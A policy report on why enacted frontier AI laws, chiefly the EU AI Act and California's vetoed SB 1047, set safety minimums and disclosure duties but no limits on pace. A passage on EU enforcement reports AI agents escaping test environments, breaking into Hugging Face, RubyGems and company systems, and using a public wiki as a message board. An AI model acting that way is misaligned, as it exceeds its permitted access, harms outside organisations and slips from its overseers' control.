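# Why enacted frontier AI laws chose safety minimums and disclosure over limits on pace

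## Safety minimums, disclosure duties and limits on pace

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first, the European Union's AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. The state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it finds, measures and reduces catastrophic risks from its models, meaning risks of mass casualties or very large damage. None of these laws limits how fast the models may improve.

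In public debate, people usually don't distinguish between safety minimums, disclosure duties and limits on pace, which makes it hard to discuss why legislators chose one kind of rule over another.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The models that meet this definition change every few months, so legislators have looked for a measurable criterion and have usually settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore take 100,000 of those chips about 16 weeks at their full rated speed, and longer in practice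 because chips never reach that speed.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, set at 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act. Compute is practical for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, which keeps small companies out of scope. But it is a poor measure of danger. Capabilities are already an imperfect proxy for risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as an even less direct one. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend thresholds only as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should inform which safeguards the developer needs.

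A threshold that triggers obligations is easy to misread as a ceiling, partly because the same sort of number can serve as either. Under the EU Act, a developer that passes 10^25 FLOP acquires some obligations but can still train the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an international regime with an actual ceiling, in which states prohibit training above a specified amount of compute, monitor chips to catch violations, and restrict research that would undermine the prohibition.

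### Four kinds of rule

A *disclosure duty* requires a developer to publish or report information, such as its safety plans, test results or details of an incident. A developer that discloses this information honestly can meet the duty in full even if its model is dangerous.

A *safety minimum* is a level of care, testing or security that a developer must meet however fast it advances. A typical example is a requirement to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Statutes often combine safety minimums with disclosure. If a law makes a company publish a safety framework and follow it, the company has in effect written its own minimum.

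A *release gate* bars a developer from releasing a model, or from using it, until the developer meets a condition or an authority approves.

A *limit on pace* restricts how fast AI capabilities, or an input such as training compute, may grow. Examples are pauses, caps and mandatory waiting periods.

Some writers define pacing more broadly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) counts safety gates as a type of pacing, alongside limits on inputs and speed limits proper. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level arrive. By that definition, almost anything that causes delay could count, including a slow safety test. Gates are still worth treating separately because a gate opens as soon as the developer satisfies its condition, so a company that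 does this quickly is barely delayed.

Leicht insists on separating pacing from safety legislation. A person can want models to meet safety standards without wanting to slow frontier AI development, or can oppose every substantive safety rule and still want slower progress so that society and its cyberdefenders have time to react.

The kinds of rule also differ in what a regulator must observe to enforce them. For a disclosure duty, an official can begin by reading the documents. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists what regulators would have to observe to enforce various pacing rules, and the requirements are demanding. If the rule reserves minimum shares of a company's compute for customers and for safety research, the regulator must know how the company classifies its compute. If the rule keeps new models out of AI research for some months, the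 regulator must know which model the researchers are using. If the rule caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, somebody has to estimate that risk.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer trains its largest model this year with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to multiply that by five every year. Both figures are plausible. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table gives the largest run the developer could carry out under each of four rules.

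| Rule | Next year (FLOP) | The year after (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: the developer's plan | 1.5 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^27 |
| (a) Duties begin at 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^27 |
| (b) Cap of 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| (c) At most a doubling each year | 6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| (d) 60-day wait before a new model may be used in capabilities research | 1.5 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^27 |

Under (a), the developer is already at three times the threshold, and next year it will be at fifteen times. It must meet whatever duties the law sets, but it can train any model it chooses. Its duties would be the same if it planned a hundredfold increase instead of a fivefold one.

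Under (b), the developer's planned run for next year is illegal. The developer may train with at most 10^27 FLOP, next year or later, which is 3.3 times this year's run and two thirds of what it wanted. The cap constrains the leader first. A rival that trained at 10^26 FLOP this year and grew at the same rate would reach 5 × 10^26 next year, well below the cap, and would not be constrained until the year after.

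A cap on compute does not stop capabilities from improving, because developers keep finding methods that get more out of the same number of operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued such innovations, calculated what fraction developers could have found under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

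Under (c), the developer may train at 6 × 10^26 FLOP next year, or 40 percent of its plan. That is stricter than the cap, but the rule becomes looser than the cap the year after, when a second doubling takes the limit past 10^27 FLOP. The permitted runs keep growing but fall further behind the plan each year. The run the developer wanted to do next year becomes legal only in the third year, when its plan would have called for a run about sixteen times larger than the rule allows.

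Rule (d) does not restrict training. The developer can sell its 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP model the day training ends, but for 60 days its researchers must use older models when they work on future ones. This is a minor inconvenience for a company that produces one big model a year. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If every new model has to wait 60 days before it helps to build its successor, there can be at most six generations in a year, though the rule does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months.

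### The test, and some unclear cases

These rules can be sorted by whether they forbid any rate of progress to a developer that meets all its duties. Rule (a) does not, while (b) and (c) plainly do. Rule (d) does so only narrowly, because training compute may grow at any speed, but a company whose models produced their own successors every month would be breaking the law. The same test works equally well on the EU AI Act, California's vetoed SB 1047 and enacted SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

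The test concerns what a law forbids, which does not always indicate how much the law slows anyone down in practice.

A safety minimum can cause a delay without limiting pace. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wanted time to improve the protection of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It took both steps voluntarily. If a statute had required the same safeguards, the delay would have been just as long, but the statute would still contain no limit on pace, because a company that had its safeguards ready in November could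 have started training then.

Release gates can be more disruptive than that. In 2026 US export controls forced the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Weeks off the market are expensive, but a gate on a finished model doesn't limit the size of the next one. If the gate covers only release, the company can also keep using the model internally, including for research.

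A delayed laboratory can also make up some of the lost time. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months whether or not it is advancing. A laboratory that starts a year late can therefore follow the original research path with an eighth of its compute, whereas one that started on time needed half. If the late starter still puts half its compute into research, it moves faster than the original schedule.

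A ceiling on risk is the hardest case to classify. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government might eventually require each company to incur less than a 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan's analysis suggests that such a rule can limit pace, even though it doesn't mention speed and so looks like a safety minimum. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from operating a powerful system, and some comes from advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. The second part depends on how far the frontier moves, so a company that takes two such steps in one month roughly doubles its risk from advancing that month. For any given state of safety knowledge, a tight enough monthly ceiling therefore forbids some speeds. That makes it a limit on pace, unlike a rule that each model must pass a fixed test, which the developer can run whenever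 it is ready.

Nobody can say in advance what speed of development a risk ceiling would allow. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would, without protection, carry about 57 times the permitted monthly risk. Bringing it under the ceiling would take at least 17 months of safety research using all of the laboratory's compute. Those numbers come from forecasters' judgments, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides less than the scenario assumes, meeting the same ceiling would take much longer.

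### Why the choice matters

Safety minimums and disclosure don't address the main worry of people who want to limit the pace of AI development. Leicht points out that regular reporting works badly as oversight if a lot can go wrong between quarterly reports, and that legislating becomes difficult when a bill takes longer to pass than a model generation lasts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary and that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort. A binding limit on pace would hold competitors to the same speed, at least within one jurisdiction.

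Even supporters of limits on pace disagree on how far to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which could be set through a waiting period, but describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Draft bills such as the SAFE AI Act in the US Congress have brought limits on pace into legislative debate, but these limits remain proposals.

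The opposing camp includes US President Donald Trump, who called the warnings exaggerated (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He sees AI as a contest with China in which light regulation keeps the United States ahead, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). A limit on pace conflicts with that aim because it holds back whoever is in front, but a company can publish a safety framework and keep its lead.

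There are four possible explanations for why legislators set safety minimums and disclosure duties but did not limit pace. AI companies may have lobbied successfully against anything stricter. Limits on pace may be too hard to define, enforce or defend in court. Legislators may have feared that a limit would let China take the lead, or drive companies and investment elsewhere. Or they may have copied the leading companies' existing practice of writing safety frameworks and publishing test results.

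## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk

Most of the EU AI Act regulates uses of AI in areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Its rules for frontier models fill one short chapter, which lawmakers added during the negotiations and which has applied since August 2025. The chapter requires developers to report serious incidents and to find and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

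### How models got into the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The bill sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others unregulated. Models that can both write a poem and debug a program didn't fit this scheme because they have no single purpose. The member states' governments, who negotiate through the Council, had started discussing general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, but their position of December 2022 left the details to a later act. EU policymakers decided to cover the models themselves after the launch, as Bertuzzi (2026) recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*.

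The European Parliament's June 2023 text went much further, putting binding duties on every developer of a "foundation model", whatever the model's size. Before release, the developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and register the model in an EU database.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this approach. They argued that the risks lie in applications of AI and that the law should regulate those. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising model developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha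 respectively.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It set documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models and added safety duties for a small upper tier, identified mainly by training compute. The three governments lost on the main point, since the duties are legally binding and carry fines. They did get their codes, but as a way to comply with the law rather than a substitute for it.

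None of the three institutions' negotiating texts contained a cap on compute, a pause, or any other limit on pace. The dispute was about whether model developers should have binding duties at all. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and a dozen members of Parliament working on the Act answered it the next month. They shared some of the letter's concerns and promised rules for powerful models within the Act, but they did not take up the pause. Individual members filed thousands of amendments, so someone may have proposed a limit, but no institution adopted one.

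### Which models the rules cover

Article 51 of the Act (European Commission consolidated text) classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Current frontier models pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP very early in training. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP crosses it when one thirtieth complete. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their compute budgets in advance, so they usually know before training begins, and the two weeks start when they know.

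A developer can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

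Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". A threshold that moves with the industry makes sense for picking out a handful of leading companies, but it would make little sense as a cap on training compute because it would hold nobody back. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that the duties would fall on only 5 to 15 developers. In a statement printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross 10^25 FLOP within a few years and asked the Commission to raise the number or find a better criterion.

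### The four duties in Article 55

The European Union's Article 55 places four duties on developers of models with systemic risk:

1. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
2. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
3. They must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".
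4. They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The third duty requires disclosure, and the others set safety minimums. All four lack detail. Article 55 does not define "adequate" cybersecurity or set a level of risk above which a developer has to stop. A company could read the second duty as requiring it to reduce risk somewhat and then continue.

Under Article 56, the AI Office organises codes of practice that spell out what the duties involve. Adherence is voluntary. Developers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't adhere to one must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July. According to Bertuzzi, most leading Western developers signed, with Meta the notable exception.

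### The Code of Practice, and when a developer must stop

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote the safety and security chapter over nine months, in several rounds, with comments from developers, civil society groups and other specialists. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice".

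Under the chapter, a company first writes a safety framework. For each major risk, it defines tiers that must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the current model has reached. The company also lists the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

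During training, the company runs quick tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of compute. Before release, it does a full assessment in which it identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin because the tests may have missed something. Every company must assess four groups of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

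Under Measure 4.2 of the chapter, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has itself judged the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, then before going on it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This is stricter than an ordinary condition on release because it also covers development and internal use.

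Suppose a company's framework has a tier for models that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and allows these models on the market only with filters that block dangerous requests. A new model reaches this tier, and outside experts testing it get past the filters in an afternoon. The company has to withhold the model, but if it repairs the filters in three weeks and the next assessment goes well, it can release the model in the fourth week.

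The company doesn't need anyone's permission at any point. It wrote the tiers, ran the assessment and decided that the risks were acceptable. The chapter calls for outside evaluators to take part, and a company that uses none has to justify this. The AI Office doesn't approve the result, but by the time the model goes on sale it receives a "Model Report" with the company's reasons for going ahead. A company acting in good faith can send a short interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

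A company that dislikes the result of applying its own criteria could also rewrite them. It would have to record the change and the reasons for it, and send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days. Officials could then compare the versions and ask questions, which makes it harder to weaken the criteria quietly. But they might not notice in time. The chairs thought the AI Office was badly understaffed and wanted its safety unit expanded to 100 people.

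The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

Each Model Report describes how the company has used the model to develop other models and which techniques it intends to use over the next six months, including the use of AI to improve AI. Together with the forecasts in the framework, this gives the AI Office a fair amount of what a regulator would want to know before limiting pace. But the Code attaches no consequence to a fast schedule as such, so a company that expects to reach its next risk tier in four months has the same duties as one that expects to need four years.

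### The Commission's powers

The Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office instead of leaving them to national authorities. Under Article 91, it can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and require access for that purpose, including to source code. According to a recital printed with Article 94, independent experts may do the testing on its behalf.

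Article 93 has the strongest measures. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, or that it reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a dialogue in which the developer offers to fix the problem, and the Commission can then make the offer binding.

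Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Cornelißen (2026) sets out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A company can also be fined for giving a false or incomplete answer to an information request or for refusing access to a model.

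A recall would hurt a company commercially, but it would only affect the model's availability on the EU market. The company could still sell the same model in the United States, and Article 93 mentions no power to halt the training of the next one. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, on how a company can get around a recall more simply by saying that it has shut down the offending model and is now using another. Pandit would like regulators to spell out which mitigation measures they can require, perhaps including cutting a model off from the internet until the company has fixed its safety problems.

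### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In the year between the two dates, officials and companies held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. These remain the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and it reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

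Meanwhile, the EU loosened other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from the drive for simpler rules that followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, took effect in late July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some of them, but left the dates for the model rules unchanged. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported the postponement alongside the start of model enforcement. The Commission's edition of the Act flags every passage that the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51, 52, 91 and 93 have no flags. The EU therefore gave relief to companies that build AI into products such as recruitment tools, but did not change frontier developers' safety duties.

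The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received requests, and most of them were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

A series of accidents then became the first real test of the new powers. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company filed an incident report. On 11 September, researchers described an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report that the Act required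 on that incident. The same day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models. A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

The closest thing so far to a case against particular companies came in October, when the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests,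 according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored, but did not name the recipients.

By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall. It had held its new powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence that it is reluctant to use them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

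### Models still in the laboratory

The autumn's incidents happened during testing, and the Act is unclear about testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) separately excludes research and testing before release from the whole Act. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a closed test environment doesn't fit that definition well.

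Lawyers who spoke to the press about the October investigation concluded that the research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach, but the Commission told Soares that the duties apply across a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's text partly supports the Commission. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Article 52 requires companies to notify the Commission before a model is finished, which suggests that its oversight extends to unfinished models. But Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel points out that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

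Both readings could be partly right. If a company releases a model, the Commission can plausibly examine how the company trained and tested it. This is harder to justify for a model that never goes on sale, because the company never places it on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories have also promised in the Code to manage risks during development, so the Commission can hold them to their own frameworks even where its authority under the Act is doubtful. But signatories use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and a company could argue that the Code can't bind it to duties the Act doesn't impose.

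Internal use raises the same problem, and it matters more for the pace of progress because a developer might keep its best model to itself and use it for AI research. Recital 97 of the Act exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for serving customers and do not affect people's rights. The Commission explains in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. For models in general, its *General FAQ* confirms that the Act covers those used in internal processes essential to a product or service. An unreleased frontier model that writes the code for a company's chatbot would therefore seem to be covered.

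A model that only designs and trains its own successor is a harder case. The company would call that research before market placement, and the wording of the definition supports that reading. The Commission could reply that doing a company's research for months is a use of the model like any other, and that under the recital, models with systemic risk should be covered in every case. No court has ruled on this. Even if the Commission is right, the company would have to assess this use, keep its risks acceptable and describe it in a report, but it would not have to wait before using the model this way.

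### Does the Act limit pace?

The Act does not limit how fast a developer can progress, provided it meets all its duties. The hypothetical developer planning fivefold growth would go from 30 times the EU threshold this year to 150 times next year. It would have the same four duties in both years, though evaluating the stronger model would probably take more work.

The only fixed interval before a release is in the Code, which requires a company to have confirmed its safety framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. This doesn't delay a company that plans ahead, because it can write the framework while the model is still training and reuse it, with updates, for later models.

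The stop in Measure 4.2 comes closer to a limit on pace. But under a monthly risk ceiling of the kind Gan analyses, the risks of successive steps add up, whereas under the Code a company judges one model at a time. If it builds four models in a year and finds each acceptable, the Code does not limit their combined risk.

The difference between these rules and a pause would shrink if a model reached a risk tier for which nobody knew adequate safeguards. A company that applied its framework honestly could not proceed until someone invented them, even if that took two years. But the stop would bind only that company, end once the safeguards existed, and depend on the company's own judgment of what is acceptable. A competitor with looser criteria could continue unless the AI Office intervened.

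The Act causes some delay in selling finished models. Bertuzzi expects that some of the most advanced models may reach Europeans a few weeks later than other customers, while companies finish compliance work.

The Commission cannot turn these rules into a limit on pace by itself. It can change the compute threshold, but passing the threshold would still only trigger the four duties. It can act against a model whose risks worry it, but it has no power to set a rate of growth for the industry. That would require new legislation, which the Commission was not seeking as of autumn 2026. In her State of the Union speech in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" AI. Asked that week about Amodei's proposal to slow development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce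 security safeguards. On 9 October, the scientists who advise the AI Office held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

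## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

Two months after EU negotiators settled their rules for frontier models, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which was aimed at the same models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions over seven months. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill was stronger than any frontier AI law a US state has since enacted. Its final text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and early drafts barred them from starting to train one. But no version capped compute or capability.

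### The February bill

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It also covered models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks, which would have brought in smaller models as training methods became more efficient.

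The bill centered on "hazardous capabilities", abilities that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These disasters were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity.

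Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety. It could do so if the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked such capabilities or had already passed this check. A developer that succeeded was exempt from most of the other duties. A company trying to build the most capable model yet could not use this comparison, so the full duties would mostly have fallen on developers advancing the frontier.

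Before training those models, the developer had to protect the weights against sophisticated attackers and be able to shut down the model and every copy in its possession. It also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework, that described its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If there was still an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed disasters, the developer had to "refrain from initiating training". A similar clause applied to release.

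The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to issue safety standards, review developers' annual certificates and charge fees for its work. It required the Attorney General to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe somebody was violating it. A court could impose a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, even if nobody had been harmed, but could order a model deleted only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent.

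### The June rewrite

By April, the bill's procedures had become more lenient. The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) let the Attorney General choose whether to sue and let developers choose whether to seek the exemption for safe models. It also added a requirement relevant to recursive self-improvement. A developer's protocol had to explain how its tests accounted for the possibility of a model helping to create another model with hazardous capabilities.

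The bar on starting training survived these changes and was still in the bill when the Senate passed it on 21 May. The vote was 32 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

The Assembly removed the bar. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed a thorough rewrite of the bill, which substituted a general duty to take reasonable measures against unreasonable risks. The committee explained most of its amendments at length but gave no specific reason for this one.

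The likely reason is a problem the committee discussed in connection with the exemption for safe models. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to establish that a model was safe before training it, but could find out only by training it. The committee agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist yet, and it abolished the exemption, so every covered model carried the full duties. A bar on starting training requires the same kind of forecast. Developers have some evidence in advance, such as the behaviour of their previous model, but a court would find it hard to decide from this whether an unbuilt model's risk was unreasonable.

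The committee made the rule on release stricter. The existing text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee, citing a dictionary, worried that this only obliged them to try, so it changed the wording to a plain prohibition. It also added a requirement that, from 2028, developers obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model, which would have given the auditor a say in whether the model was released.

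By this time the bill was narrower. It covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, and it no longer included the clause on models with similar performance. The committee estimated that training the most advanced models of the day had taken about a tenth as many operations. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could change the operations threshold, but only the Legislature could change the cost threshold, apart from inflation adjustments.

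The cost test kept startups out of the bill, but it would also have shrunk the bill's coverage as computing got cheaper. Running 10^26 operations takes about 88 million A100 chip-hours at full rated speed, using Heim and Koessler's figure for the chip. At $2 an hour, a run slightly above that size costs about $177 million and the bill applies. At $1 an hour, the same run costs $88 million and the bill no longer applies, although the model is just as capable. A cap on compute would instead constrain more companies as prices fell, because more could afford to reach it.

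The privacy committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 0, and the Assembly's Judiciary Committee followed on 2 July by 9 to 1.

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would not support the bill without substantial changes. It mainly objected that the state could enforce detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product launch.

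Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. Companies would have to publish a protocol but could decide its contents, and the state would punish them for lying about it. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
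|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Before any harm, act only against missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: fines for safety violations require harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions do not |
| Make the quality of the protocol relevant to whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
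| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted |

Parties other than Anthropic also had influence. Wiener said the amendments addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" and the needs of open source developers, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). But the final text closely matches several of Anthropic's requests.

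The August amendments reversed the February rules on what the state could do before harm occurred. Under the February version, a court could fine a developer before anyone was hurt, but could issue an injunction only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The amended bill required harm or an imminent threat for fines and let the Attorney General seek an injunction at any time. A court could therefore order a company to improve a careless protocol, but could not fine the company until harm had occurred or was imminent.

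The standard developers had to meet also changed. Earlier versions called for "reasonable assurance" that following the protocol would prevent dangerous models or the harm they could do. The August text required "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care concerns how a company behaves, so a careful company can meet the standard even if its model later causes a disaster. Courts are also familiar with this standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of the bill that California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

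In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but was not certain. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and it feared that the state's binding rules for auditors would indirectly bring back detailed enforcement.

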